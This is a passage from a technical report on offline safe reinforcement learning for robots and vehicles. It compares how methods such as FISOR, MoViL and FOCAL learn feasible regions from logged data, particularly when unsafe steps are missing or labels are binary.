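where κ is an increasing function that is zero at B = 0. If B is 1 everywhere, its rate of change is zero under every command and κ(1) is positive. Every command satisfies the condition, so the filter passes full acceleration towards the wall without altering it.

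### What the standard benchmark contains

This failure rarely shows up in published scores because the usual test data contain many accidents. Most recent methods are tested on DSRL, a public collection of logs from simulated tasks. Zheng and colleagues used 26 of these tasks, from three simulators. Nine are from Safety-Gymnasium, where a car robot must press buttons, push a box or reach goals while avoiding hazards, and walking or swimming robots must stay under a speed limit. Eight are from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged ant robots run along a track or around a circle. The other nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, with three kinds of road and three densities of traffic.

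The benchmark scores a policy on normalised reward and normalised cost. Normalised reward places the policy's total reward between the lowest and highest totals in the log. Normalised cost is an episode's total cost divided by a permitted limit, and a policy counts as safe if the result is at most 1. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. If each bad step adds one unit of cost, a policy can break the rule ten times in a Safety-Gymnasium episode and still pass, which is a lenient test for methods that aim at zero violations.

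Behaviour cloning imitates the logs, so its cost gives a rough idea of how they were made. Its average normalised cost was 6.05 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 10.58 on the Bullet tasks and 3.21 in MetaDrive. The Safety-Gymnasium figure is about 60 units of cost per episode. FISOR passed on all 26 tasks, with averages of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 in the same order. These results show that FISOR can find the boundary when the logs cross it repeatedly.

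In one robustness check, FISOR was retrained on half and on a tenth of the data. It still met the safety requirement, though by a slightly smaller margin, while every competing method tested failed at a tenth. This check shows whether FISOR needs a large log, but not how it would do on a log with no unsafe steps, because thinning the data keeps the share of unsafe steps the same.

### Deleting the failures

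Xue and colleagues tested that case on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from the same collection. They removed all the unsafe data and trained existing methods on what was left. Twelve were navigation tasks for two robots, a Point and a Car, each with two difficulty levels of Button, Goal and Push. The other five set speed limits for simulated bodies that crawl, hop, walk or swim. The researchers chose logs whose runs broke the rules to varying degrees, so the remaining steps ranged from comfortably safe states to states where a violation was unavoidable. Each score is the average of 20 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds, and a policy again passes at a normalised cost of 1 or less, which is at most 10 units of cost.

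| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| BCQ-Lagrange | 0.43 | 8.66 | 1 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |

CAPS trains several policies and, at each step, selects the highest-reward action whose predicted cost is acceptable. LSPC trains a generator of actions that the feasibility critic rates as safe, then searches those actions for high reward. CDT is a sequence model that imitates runs, conditioned on a desired total reward and total cost. BCQ-Lagrange adds the multiplier λ to an offline method that keeps to actions resembling logged ones. CCAC deliberately overestimates cost where data are sparse. If the cost labels are all zero, the cost terms in CAPS, LSPC and CDT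 no longer distinguish between actions or runs.

Some of the averages depend heavily on one task, a speed limit for a running robot called HalfCheetah, where CCAC scored 97.03 and LSPC 45.52. Without that task, CCAC's average drops to about 7.3 and LSPC's to about 4.6, which is close to behaviour cloning's. FISOR did poorly across most tasks, with a higher cost than behaviour cloning on 14 of the 17. CCAC passed three tasks, but its normalised rewards on them were 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51, so the robot stayed within the limits while making no useful progress.

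Zheng and colleagues also tested nine of the tasks, and both teams divide cost by 10, so the scores with and without the failures are comparable.

| Task | FISOR, full log | FISOR, failures deleted | Cloning, full log | Cloning, failures deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button 1 | 0.26 | 28.01 | 6.19 | 3.32 |
| Car Button 2 | 0.58 | 25.96 | 4.47 | 4.64 |
| Car Push 1 | 0.28 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
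| Car Push 2 | 0.89 | 8.04 | 3.89 | 4.14 |
| Car Goal 1 | 0.83 | 4.10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| Car Goal 2 | 0.33 | 14.56 | 3.30 | 2.96 |
| Ant Velocity | 0.00 | 10.47 | 12.19 | 11.54 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 0.00 | 16.13 | 17.93 | 4.27 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.00 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 5.70 |
| Average | 0.35 | 12.63 | 6.05 | 4.42 |

Two teams ran these experiments with somewhat different settings, so small differences mean little, but FISOR's average cost rose about 36-fold, while the cost of behaviour cloning fell by a quarter. FISOR's normalised reward rose from 0.06 to 0.80 on Car Goal 2 and from −0.02 to 0.47 on Car Button 1, as the derivation predicts for a policy that has lost its constraint. The prediction fits the Swimmer, Hopper and Walker robots less well, since FISOR earned little reward on them and still broke the speed limit. Its reward on the Swimmer was equally poor with the full log,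 so it probably has a separate weakness there.

The evidence for the Lagrangian method's version of the collapse is much weaker. On the nine shared tasks, BCQ-Lagrange averaged about 11.5 with the failures deleted and 11.4 with the full log. It was already unsafe when the labels were informative, so deleting the failures could hardly make it look worse.

Xue and colleagues ran these baselines to show the need for their own method, PROCO, which adds a written rule and simulated failures, so they might have tuned the baselines less carefully. The derivation still makes the FISOR result believable, because FISOR's critic has nothing to learn from in a log with a single label value, however well it is tuned.

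Putting back a few failures does not solve the problem. Xue and colleagues also gave FISOR 10 per cent of the unsafe data, drawn at random three times. Its average costs were 6.89, 6.75 and 7.05, and it passed on one or two of the 17 tasks. It became safe on HalfCheetah in all three draws, but its cost on Car Button 1 was still between 15 and 21. In the thinning test by Zheng and colleagues, FISOR also had about a tenth of the unsafe steps left, yet it met the safety requirement. That test reduced the safe steps by the same factor, whereas Xue and colleagues kept them all. Together, the results suggest that the critic depends on the proportion of failures in the log as well as the number, although differences between the two set-ups could explain part of the contrast.

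### Why copying did less harm

Behaviour cloning failed every task in the safe-only test, but its average cost was less than half of FISOR's. It has no critic for the missing labels to distort. It copies the typical logged action at each state, including reckless actions that preceded a deleted accident, and it drifts as small errors accumulate. Both faults cause violations, but neither actively steers the robot towards danger.

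Maximising reward with a broken critic pushes the policy towards danger, because in many of these tasks the high-reward actions are also the dangerous ones. Running faster brings more reward until the robot exceeds the speed limit, and the shortest way to a goal may pass through a hazard. The weight exp(3 A_r) makes an action with a reward advantage of 1 count about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. If only the accidents are missing from the log, the heavily weighted actions are often the ones taken just before an accident. The critic is supposed to filter out those actions, but a constant critic lets them all through.

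CDT, which is also a form of copying, supports this explanation. It conditions on a high total reward and therefore imitates the runs that earned the most reward. It had the highest average reward in the test, and its average cost was 7.84, against 4.44 for plain copying. The harm seems to grow with how strongly a method pursues reward and to depend less on the type of algorithm, although CAPS, which also pursues reward, stayed close to plain copying.

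Xue and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with Ant Circle, a task where a four-legged robot earns reward for following the circumference of a circle and breaks the rule if it crosses a boundary on the left or right. The circle extends past both boundaries, so the robot has to give up part of the reward to stay safe. They coloured each logged state by FISOR's estimate of the coming violation and overlaid the states the trained policy visited. Without unsafe samples in the log, the estimates did not separate the feasible logged states from the infeasible ones. The policy followed the reward, left the region the log covers and crossed the boundaries many times, even though FISOR extracts its policy by weighted copying.

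Another version of FISOR, trained with many additional unsafe samples, behaved safely. Since both versions use the same method, the comparison suggests that the lack of failures in the original data caused the unsafe behavior. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the pictures are better as an illustration of the average scores than as proof of a general rule.

### How close the deleted logs still come

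A log of accidents with the unsafe steps deleted still differs from a careful operator's log, because it keeps the states that led to the accidents. Suppose some drivers in the full log had hit the wall. Deletion removes the step at which the car passes the wall, but keeps the car at 6 m and 10 m/s, and at 3 m, each with a label of 0. A crash is already unavoidable from those states, and a learner can get a good deal of information from them about how the car moves at close range. A method that can infer the wall's position from some other source could use these transitions to work out which earlier states lead to a crash.

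The gentle drivers' log has no such transitions, so knowing where the wall is would not be enough. Finding the boundary is therefore harder with logs that stay far from it than with the logs in this experiment, whatever the method.

Logs that stay far from the safety boundary should be easier for plain copying. A clone of the gentle drivers brakes gently from a long way out, which leaves more room for error. The average cost of 4.44 comes from logs produced by policies that often broke the rules, so it should not be taken as the cost of copying a careful operator. Copying should still rank above optimisation on a careful operator's log, perhaps by a wider margin, but Xue and colleagues did not test one.

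### A critic trained only on caution

A critic can also be wrong because its training data come from an overly cautious policy, even when the labels include failures. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in robots that work from camera images. It is hard to write down the state of a half-open bag of sweets, or an equation for spilling it, so the robot uses a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers (a latent state) and predicts how the list changes with each action. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to recognise failure from the latent state.

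A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains two networks inside the world model. The safety policy learns to stay as far from failure as possible, and the critic estimates how safe each action is if the safety policy takes over afterwards. The algorithm stores the imagined steps in a replay buffer and fits the critic to them. Because the safety policy chooses the actions in those steps, the buffer holds mostly cautious actions. For example, a policy trained only to avoid spilling may never grasp the bag.

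At run time, a separate task policy tries to pick up the bag, and a filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one that the critic rates as safe enough. The critic must therefore score grasping, lifting and dragging the bag, which were rare in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that its estimates are poor precisely where the filter relies on them. The errors can go in either direction, so the filter may allow a spill or block a harmless grasp.

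Expectile regression does not help with this problem, because it only keeps unlogged actions out of the training targets, while a filter has to judge any action the task policy proposes, logged or not. Nakamura and colleagues instead fill the buffer with steps from both the task policy and the safety policy. They also train the failure classifier to change more gradually between safe and failed states. On a real robot arm, the two changes together raised safe task completion to 80 per cent, from 38 per cent with an earlier filter that switches abruptly to the safety policy. This result does not show how much the wider buffer contributed.

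They can widen the buffer because the world model lets them simulate new actions. The model learned from varied recordings of robot behaviour, including labelled failures. The gentle drivers' log lacks that variety and contains no failures, so the same remedy would not work with it.

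## How a region becomes too small

On the gentle drivers' log, a critic trained only on the cost labels classifies every state up to the wall as safe. Many offline methods guard against this with pessimism, treating any state or action outside the data support as dangerous. For a car at 10 m/s, a pessimistic learner puts the boundary 25 m from the wall, the closest the drivers came. That boundary is correct if the brakes fade, but if they can reach 5 m/s², the learner wrongly classifies the 15 m of usable road between 10 m and 25 m as unsafe.

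The loss grows with the square of the speed. Stopping takes v²/4 metres with gentle braking and v²/10 metres with full braking, so the loss is 60 m at 20 m/s and 135 m at 30 m/s.

Pessimism about actions makes the safe region too small, and it can also cause a crash. Suppose the firm-braked car is 24 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a metre too close for gentle braking. Braking at 3 m/s² would stop it within 17 m, but the logs contain no braking at 3 m/s². A learner that rates every unlogged action as dangerous therefore chooses the gentle braking found in the logs and hits the wall.

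### When few drivers log the saving action

Methods like FISOR, which fit the minimum over logged actions only, aim for a region between these extremes. It contains the states from which logged actions alone can keep satisfying the rule. This is behaviour-supported feasibility, and the region it defines is never larger than the true one. It can be larger than any single driver's region because the recursion joins pieces of different trips. For example, if one driver brakes hard only above 5 m/s and another only below it, the learner can combine the two into a full emergency stop.

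Each piece has to be in the log, though. Suppose a different fleet drives at every distance and brakes fully on one step in a hundred. With unlimited data, its behaviour-supported region reaches 10 m. Stopping from there takes 20 consecutive steps of full braking, each lasting 0.1 s, so the log must contain full braking near all 20 states. The chance of this is about 1 in 9,000 with 100 logged steps near each state, about 37 per cent with 300, and above 99.9 per cent with 1,000. This calculation treats steps as independent, and a network also generalises from neighbouring states, which closes some gaps. Even so, far more data is needed when the action that keeps the car safe is rare, especially at the boundary, where the car must brake fully at every step.

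### A minimum that stops short

A saving action can also be in the log and still fail to count. At FISOR's setting of τ = 0.9, the expectile settles near the lowest logged values without reaching them. With h at −1 or 25, an action that leads to lasting safety has a value of −1 and one that breaks the rule at once has a value of about 25. If a share p of the logged actions at a state is safe, the fitted value is

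V_h = (2.5(1 − p) − 0.9p) / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

This is zero or less only if p is at least 2.5/3.4, or about 74 per cent. At τ = 0.99 the requirement falls to about 20 per cent, and a true minimum would need only one safe action.

The inflation also builds up from step to step. Suppose the car is crossing a narrow bridge, and at every step one logged steering action in five takes it over the edge. At the last step before the far bank, V_h comes out at about −0.3, where the true value is −1. One step earlier, the best logged actions lead to a state with this inflated value, and V_h rises to about +0.4. The learner therefore classifies the whole bridge except its last step as infeasible, although at every step four drivers in five steered correctly. With τ = 0.99, V_h still rises above zero about 17 steps from the far bank.

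FISOR's other safeguards also tend to shrink the region. It trains two Q_h networks and uses the higher output. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the higher output is too high by 0.56σ on average. In a simple navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that a smaller τ gave a smaller region. They considered this acceptable because a smaller region tends to produce safe policies.

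*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design, with the same values of −1 and 25, a lower expectile and the higher of two critics. Its method, FOCAL, also discards any logged step where V_h is positive but Q_h is zero or less, because an exact minimum could never produce that pair. An incomplete minimum can, as it does one step before the last on the bridge, where V_h is about +0.4 and the correct steering actions have a Q_h of about −0.3. The rule discards those actions and keeps the fatal ones. Further back, the correct actions also have a positive Q_h, so FOCAL keeps every action, including the fatal ones, and copies them all with equal weight. In both cases an added term pulls the policy towards lower predicted hazard. In FISOR these states only reduce reward, because its recovery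 mode gives the correct actions nearly all the weight. FOCAL met the cost limit on every benchmark task its developers evaluated, so either such states are uncommon there or the added term is strong enough.

### Noise around zero

The summed-cost critic has even less room for error, because its correct value at every feasible state is exactly zero, and its errors also accumulate. If the network overstates the next state's value by 0.001 on average, the recursion with γ = 0.99 turns this into an error of about 0.1 at every feasible state. The same bias in V_h would move a feasible state from −1 to −0.9, which is still well below zero.

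A tolerance above zero helps only if it exceeds the accumulated error. In the navigation task, Zheng and colleagues accepted any state with V_c up to 0.001, and the summed-cost region was still much too small. A tolerance of 0.1 would exceed the bias in the example above, but it would also admit a state from which one run in twenty ends in a crash.

### Shrinking the region layer by layer

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the build-up by learning a sequence of sets in place of a single graded value. (Viability is the control-theory word for what this report calls feasibility.) Their method, MoViL, starts with K₀, the set of all states that break no rule now. Each further set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous one:

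K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ {s : some action leads from s into K_k}

K_k therefore holds the states from which the system can stay safe for the next k steps. For the car braking firmly from 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, K₀ begins at the wall, K₅ about 4.4 m from it, K₁₀ at 7.5 m and K₂₀ at 10 m. The boundary then stays at 10 m because the car has stopped. The state at 6 m is in K₇ but not in K₈. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to exactly the feasible region if the dynamics are continuous, the initial safe set is closed and the available actions form a closed, bounded set.

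MoViL learns these sets from a log by labeling each step 1 if it broke no rule and its next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network then estimates the probability that a logged action in a given state is labeled 1. Training gives positive labels 199 times the weight of negative ones (τ = 0.995), and a calibration step on separate data removes the resulting distortion. A state stays in the set if its calibrated probability is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set at 0.1.

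On the bridge, 80 per cent of the logged actions receive a 1 at every layer, so every state stays in the set. Each layer rounds its result to yes or no before passing it on, which stops the inflation that ruined the expectile's estimate. But rounding can also remove safe states. If only 8 per cent of the drivers steered correctly at one point on the bridge, MoViL would remove that state, and no later layer could restore it. Actions that lead to it would receive a 0 at the next layer, so the state before it might also fall below the threshold, and the exclusion could spread back to the near bank. Wrongly keeping a state does less lasting harm, because any later layer can still remove it.

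MoViL therefore requires the kth layer to keep any state that was followed by at least k violation-free steps in the log, whatever the network estimates. This protects a state for only as many layers as there are recorded safe steps after it. If a driver stops from 12 m and the recording ends 20 steps later, the state at 12 m loses its protection at layer 21.

The recovery theorem gives conditions under which the learned sets are neither too large nor too small. It assumes deterministic dynamics and considers any set C of safe states in which, at every state, a logged action stays safely in C with probability at least α. If the network's estimates are never more than ε₋ too low or ε₊ too high, and

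ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then every learned set contains C and contains no state that is truly infeasible over that number of steps. A suitable p_min exists only if α is greater than ε₋ + ε₊. If at least 15 per cent of logged actions are safe everywhere in C, and the estimates can be 3 points too low or 5 points too high, any threshold above 5 and up to 12 per cent works. If the errors add up to 15 points or more, none does. For the fleet that brakes fully on one step in a hundred, they would have to total less than one point.

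The accuracy condition applies to every state in the previous set, including states that no driver visited. The gentle drivers' log provides no evidence that the condition holds there. No step in the log breaks a rule, so every label is 1 at every layer, and a network that outputs 1 everywhere fits the labels perfectly. MoViL then accepts the state at 6 m, as FISOR's critic does. MoViL's threshold applies to the share of safe actions among those logged at a state, so it offers no protection at states with no logged actions.

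### A test against the true region

Wang and Zhang checked the learned sets on a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.8. They used a numerical solver to compute the reference region on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points over the car's position and heading. They compared MoViL with FISOR and with FVI, which uses the car's true equations of motion, on 60,000 test states and three random seeds. Overlap in the table is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

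| Method | Overlap with the reference | Infeasible states accepted (falsely safe) | Feasible states rejected (falsely unsafe) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI (true dynamics) | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL came closest to the reference, although its lead over FVI is about as large as its variation between seeds. FISOR made no dangerous errors. For a machine that must never crash, rejecting 5.52 per cent of the usable states may be better than accepting 0.42 per cent of the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

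Wang and Zhang generated 200,000 transitions for this test, deliberately starting some trips near the obstacle and choosing the steering either at random or at its limits. The log therefore contained collisions, near-collisions and the hardest possible turns close to the boundary, none of which the gentle drivers produced. The result shows that MoViL can locate a boundary when the log covers both sides of it. The horizon was also short, since average overlap passed 99 per cent by the eighth layer, or 0.8 s of driving. The test therefore gives little evidence about the long horizons for which Wang and Zhang designed the method.

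They attribute FISOR's caution to its threshold, arguing that under discounting a value of zero does not exactly match the true boundary. This mismatch exists, but it should enlarge the region. If the true V_h is inserted into the discounted operator, the right-hand side becomes a weighted average of h(s) and the larger of h(s) and V_h(s′). Under the best action, the second term equals V_h(s), and h(s) is never above V_h(s), so the average cannot exceed V_h(s). Repeating the update can only lower the value further. Exact discounting can therefore make an infeasible state look feasible, as it did for the car at 9.5 m, but it cannot make a feasible state look infeasible, which was the only kind of error FISOR made in this test.

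The incomplete minimum would make the learned region too small, as observed. Close to the obstacle, only a hard turn saves the car, and many of the logged actions there are too weak or turn the wrong way. At τ = 0.9, these fatal actions raise V_h. This explanation is consistent with the navigation experiment of Zheng and colleagues, where a smaller τ shrank the region. Taking the higher of two critics would add to the effect, as would a network that smooths over a sharp boundary. Wang and Zhang ran FISOR with its published settings, so their test cannot separate these causes. Repeating it with a higher τ and the same γ would separate them.

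### What caution costs in reward

A safe region that excludes too much limits how much reward the policy can earn. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) is an offline method that assigns high costs to unlogged actions as well as unsafe ones. Wang and Zhang ran it on the nine MetaDrive driving tasks. It stayed within the cost limit on every task, but its normalised rewards were between −0.08 and −0.04, which means it did worse than the worst recorded drive each time. Zheng and colleagues had also reported negative rewards for CPQ on all nine tasks. The penalty does not reliably keep the policy safe either. On a task where a ball runs along a track, both papers report a CPQ reward of 0.85 and a cost of 13.67 times the limit.

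On the same driving tasks, MoViL averaged a reward of 0.58 with cost at 3 per cent of the limit, while FISOR averaged 0.40 with cost at 38 per cent. The more accurate region explains only part of that difference. MoViL's policy copies the best fifth of the trips that stayed within the cost limit, and uses the learned sets only to check each proposed action. If an action fails, the policy takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost. When Wang and Zhang removed the check on eight other tasks, reward was highest and cost rose almost to the limit, so the reward came from copying good trips and the region's role was to keep the cost down.

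The threshold p_min sets how much evidence a state needs to stay in the region, and a stricter threshold did not always make the policy safer. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 cut the cost substantially but also lowered the reward. At 0.3 the reward fell further and the cost rose again. One likely reason is that a smaller region rules out more actions, so the policy uses its fallback more often, and the fallback critic predicts cost assuming the old drivers take over afterwards. On a similar task with a car, thresholds above 0.1 lost reward for little reduction in cost, and on one MetaDrive task the threshold made little difference. Wang and Zhang compared these settings by running the policies in the simulator, which is impossible with only a log.

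A more selective pessimism penalises sparse data more than dense data. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group the logged states into clusters and measure how widely each cluster spreads around its centre. They convert the spread into a weight of at least 1, larger for sparser clusters, and multiply every logged cost by the weight of its cluster. On random problems with 50 states and four actions, the method did about as well as an established method that computes an upper bound on cost, and it took less computation. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the sparsity weights earned more reward than a single multiplier applied to every cost and tuned to meet the limit. Both tests are small, but they support varying caution with the density of the data.

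The weights multiply the cost, however, so they would change nothing on the gentle drivers' log, where the cost is always zero, and the critic would still accept every state. Adding a penalty where data are thin, or manufacturing unsafe examples beyond the edge of the data, would have an effect even without failures. Either would bring the boundary back towards 25 m, because the data thin out where the drivers stopped going.

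### When staying inside the log is enough

Someone who only wants a safe policy may not need the true boundary. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives strong support for this view. It trained offline methods on logs whose rewards were replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. In one log, a simulated one-legged robot stayed upright for 457 steps on average, and each recording ended when it fell. ATAC, a method with proven pessimism guarantees, kept the robot upright for 998 of 1,000 steps after training on the negated rewards, compared with 808 after training on the true reward.

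This happens because a pessimistic method assigns low values to outcomes outside the data, so it favors trajectories that stay inside the data for as long as possible. The log contained long stretches of hopping and nothing after a fall, so staying inside it meant staying upright. The paper calls this property positive data bias. A log has it to the degree that every policy which stays within the log and is nearly optimal for the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

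This bias is absent from many logs. The running robot HalfCheetah cannot end an episode by falling, so all its recordings have the same length. With wrong rewards, the methods at best roughly matched its logged behaviour in most cases. Logs from many different policies also weakened the effect, because a policy can stay inside such data in many ways. The effect also depends on the method. On one mixed log with negated rewards, implicit Q-learning, which FISOR uses to learn its reward values, kept the one-legged robot upright for only 88 steps, compared with 910 for ATAC.

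The paper derives two conditions for safety. The log must cover only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within the log's support. A pessimistic method that satisfies the theorem's assumptions will then visit only safe states with high probability. The gentle drivers' log meets both conditions, since braking at 2 m/s² from 25 m is safe in all three worlds and always stays within the data. The result guarantees a policy that drives like the gentle drivers, but doesn't show whether the car could stop from 12 m.

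Logs that contain states where a crash is already unavoidable are a harder test. The paper notes that anyone can meet the first condition by deleting unsafe steps, and it does not require every logged state to have a safe action. In the accident log with its unsafe steps deleted, for example, a car 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a label of 0. Every continuation from there passes the wall within eight steps and so leaves the data. If the method assigns the worst value outside the data and carries that value back eight steps, it will avoid the state at 6 m even though no label marks it as dangerous. It would then be using the edge of the log in place of the missing cost labels, which FISOR's feasibility critic cannot do.

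The argument fails if the log makes the end of the data look like a state where the robot can safely stay. When a log marks a step as terminal, learning methods assume that nothing bad happens afterwards. According to the paper, a fall marked this way becomes an unsafe resting state inside the data, and the robot can then "survive" by falling. Its experiments therefore left out the final steps of the recordings. The same problem arises if an operator stops a robot just before an unavoidable collision and marks the episode as complete. The theory also ignores how hard it can be to find a surviving policy by optimisation, and a real network may not represent the edge of the data sharply.

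The direct evidence comes from 16 Safety-Gymnasium tasks whose logs had all unsafe steps deleted. ATAC met the cost limit on nine of them and a related method, PSPI, on six. Both failed every task that involved moving in a circle, with costs from 2.4 to 6 times the limit. The paper reports that these results are similar overall to those of the best existing safe methods, which had the full logs. But the paper used a cost limit of about 34 per episode, compared with 10 in the safe-only test by Xue and colleagues, and chose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator.

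On the scale that Xue and colleagues used, ATAC averaged about 3.6 on the six tasks in which a car robot presses buttons, pushes a box or reaches goals. In their own runs on those tasks without unsafe data, FISOR averaged 13.8 and behaviour cloning 3.1. The ATAC figure comes from a different team, so only the large gap between FISOR and the other two is informative. ATAC's pessimism avoided the damage that FISOR's reward-seeking did with a blank safety critic, but ATAC was no safer than behaviour cloning, and both reached about three times the limit of 10 units.

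## Cost labels that are rare, binary or cut off

Some logs do contain a few failures. Someone has to assign each failure a number before the feasible Bellman operator can propagate that number to earlier states, and the choice of number moves the boundary of the learned safe region.

### How large to make the unsafe label

Here h_min is the value of h on a step that keeps the rule, and h_max is its value on a step that breaks it. Zheng and colleagues set these to −1 and 25. From a doomed state, even the best policy breaks the rule after k steps, and the state's value can be worked out one step at a time.

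1. On the step that breaks the rule, the value is h_max, since no later step can have a larger h.
2. One step earlier, h is h_min and the next value is h_max, so the value is (1 − γ) h_min + γ h_max.
3. Every step further back takes the same weighted average of h_min and the value that follows it.

For a state k steps from failure, this gives

V_h = (1 − γᵏ) h_min + γᵏ h_max

The value falls from h_max towards h_min as the number of steps before failure, k, increases. With h_min = −1, it crosses zero when γᵏ = 1/(1 + h_max). Any doomed state further from failure than that is classified as feasible, even with perfect data and no approximation error. The table shows where this happens at γ = 0.99. Its last column repeats the earlier expectile calculation for a state where each logged action either leads to lasting safety or breaks the rule immediately.

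| h_max | Doomed states look feasible from | Share of logged actions that must be safe for the state to count as feasible (τ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 steps before failure | 10% |
| 5 | 179 steps | 36% |
| 25 | 325 steps | 74% |
| 100 | 460 steps | 92% |

With a binary label, choosing h_max also sets the look-ahead, a choice the feasibility value was supposed to remove. The look-ahead grows only with the logarithm of h_max, so covering 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 would take an h_max of about 23,000. Raising γ to 0.999 lengthens every look-ahead in the table about tenfold.

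With steps of 0.1 s, full braking from 10 m/s lasts 20 steps. Every state at that speed from which the car cannot avoid the wall fails within 20 steps, and all four codings give a boundary of 10 m. If the same car is recorded every 0.01 s and γ stays at 0.99, the boundary with h_max = 1 moves in to about 5.6 m, and the state at 6 m counts as feasible although the car hits the wall 0.74 s later. With h_max = 25, the boundary stays at 10 m, but at 20 m/s it is about 1.4 m short of the true 40 m.

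A larger h_max has the drawback of shrinking the learned region, as the last column shows. The more a failure counts, the more a few bad logged actions inflate the value of a state that also has a good one. Network errors also shrink the region. With labels of −1 and 25, V_h crosses zero only 4 per cent of the way up its range instead of in the middle, so an error of 4 per cent of the range is enough to reject a feasible state.

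Zheng and colleagues chose h_max = 25 because their method worked best when the average V_h was near zero, and they note that one can monitor this average without running the policy. This rule makes the boundary depend on the mix of states in the log. If a share f of the logged states is doomed, with values near h_max, and the rest have a value of −1, the average is zero when h_max is about (1 − f)/f. That gives 25 when f is about 4 per cent and 99 when f is 1 per cent, even though the car and the wall are the same.

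In practice, they set h_max to 25 for all 26 benchmark tasks, then to 1 for an imitation test on three of those tasks, all from MetaDrive. The two settings lead to different classifications of every state that is bound to fail between 69 and 324 steps ahead. Their reported tuning experiments vary the expectile and the number of candidate actions, but not h_max.

FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps the same values, and its main ablations also leave h_max fixed while varying the training objective and how widely the policy samples its actions. FOCAL also uses V_h as a measure of distance from danger, and samples a narrower range of actions as the value rises from −1 to 0. With a binary label, V_h does not strictly measure that distance. The exact V_h is −1 at every feasible state, even a centimetre inside the boundary, because the best policy from there never fails. Values between −1 and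 0 come from failures more than 324 steps away, from the expectile not fully reaching the minimum, or from the network smoothing over a sharp step. The last two tend to raise the value near danger, which may be why narrowing the range this way worked. On the four tasks tested, the adaptive range always met the cost limit and earned at least as much reward as any fixed range that also met it.

### What a signed distance adds

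A graded label such as h = −d, where d is the distance to the wall, measures how close a safe step is to a violation. A step 25 m from the wall has h = −25 and a step 3 m from it has h = −3, while a binary label gives both −1. With graded labels, a log of only successful stops can show where the rule would be broken.

On the gentle drivers' log, the critic would learn from trips that end with h just below 0. Ignoring discounting, it would give a car that starts braking at 25 m a value of about 0, the worst h on its trip, although the true value there is −15. The critic would therefore go from learning no boundary to learning one at roughly 25 m, the limit of gentle braking.

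When the log covers both sides of the boundary, a binary label can locate the boundary more accurately than a graded one. From the state at 9.5 m and 10 m/s, passing the wall is unavoidable, but with a graded label, discounting makes the state look feasible because the overrun is small. A binary label counts every violation in full. The same state passes the wall after 16 steps, so its value with the binary label is about +21 for h_max = 25 and +0.7 for h_max = 1, and both values correctly mark it as infeasible.

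The drawback is that a network has to fit a sudden jump. With h_max = 25, the exact value goes from −1 at 10 m to about 20 at 9.9 m. If the network smooths this jump into a straight ramp between 11 m and 9 m, the learned boundary falls at about 10.9 m. The graded value changes by one unit per metre, so a small error moves its boundary only a little.

Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of label. Their picture of an accurately learned region comes from a navigation task with two hazards, where h was the hazard radius minus the distance to the nearer hazard. (A sentence beside the formula reverses its sign.) The benchmark runs used the binary labels −1 and 25, so the picture does not show how well binary labels recover a region.

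A graded label needs a measurable quantity that rises steadily towards the violation. Speed works for a speed limit, and closeness works for a wall on a map. Spilling a bag of sweets provides no such quantity, and neither does an old log that records only whether an accident happened.

### When someone ends the recording early

Suppose a team practises on a test track with a removable barrier in place of the wall. When a car gets too close, a supervisor lifts the barrier and ends the recording. One recording ends with the car 6 m from the barrier and moving at 10 m/s, when a crash would have been unavoidable had the barrier stayed in place. Another ends at 12 m because the supervisor was nervous, though the car could have stopped. The last step of each recording has a cost label of 0.

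| Treatment of the last steps | Recording that ends at 6 m | Recording that ends at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| Call them safe | falsely safe | correct |
| Call them unsafe | correct | falsely unsafe |
| Leave them unlabelled | undecided until other evidence settles it | undecided until other evidence settles it |

If the learning code treats the episode as finished, it treats the steps as safe by default. The target for the last step is then h_min, so the state at 6 m has the same value as a parked car, and the recording contains no sign of danger in the states that led there. The code can instead treat the recording as interrupted and use the critic's estimate for the state that would have come next. That state is missing from the recording, so the estimate depends on whether other trips reached it.

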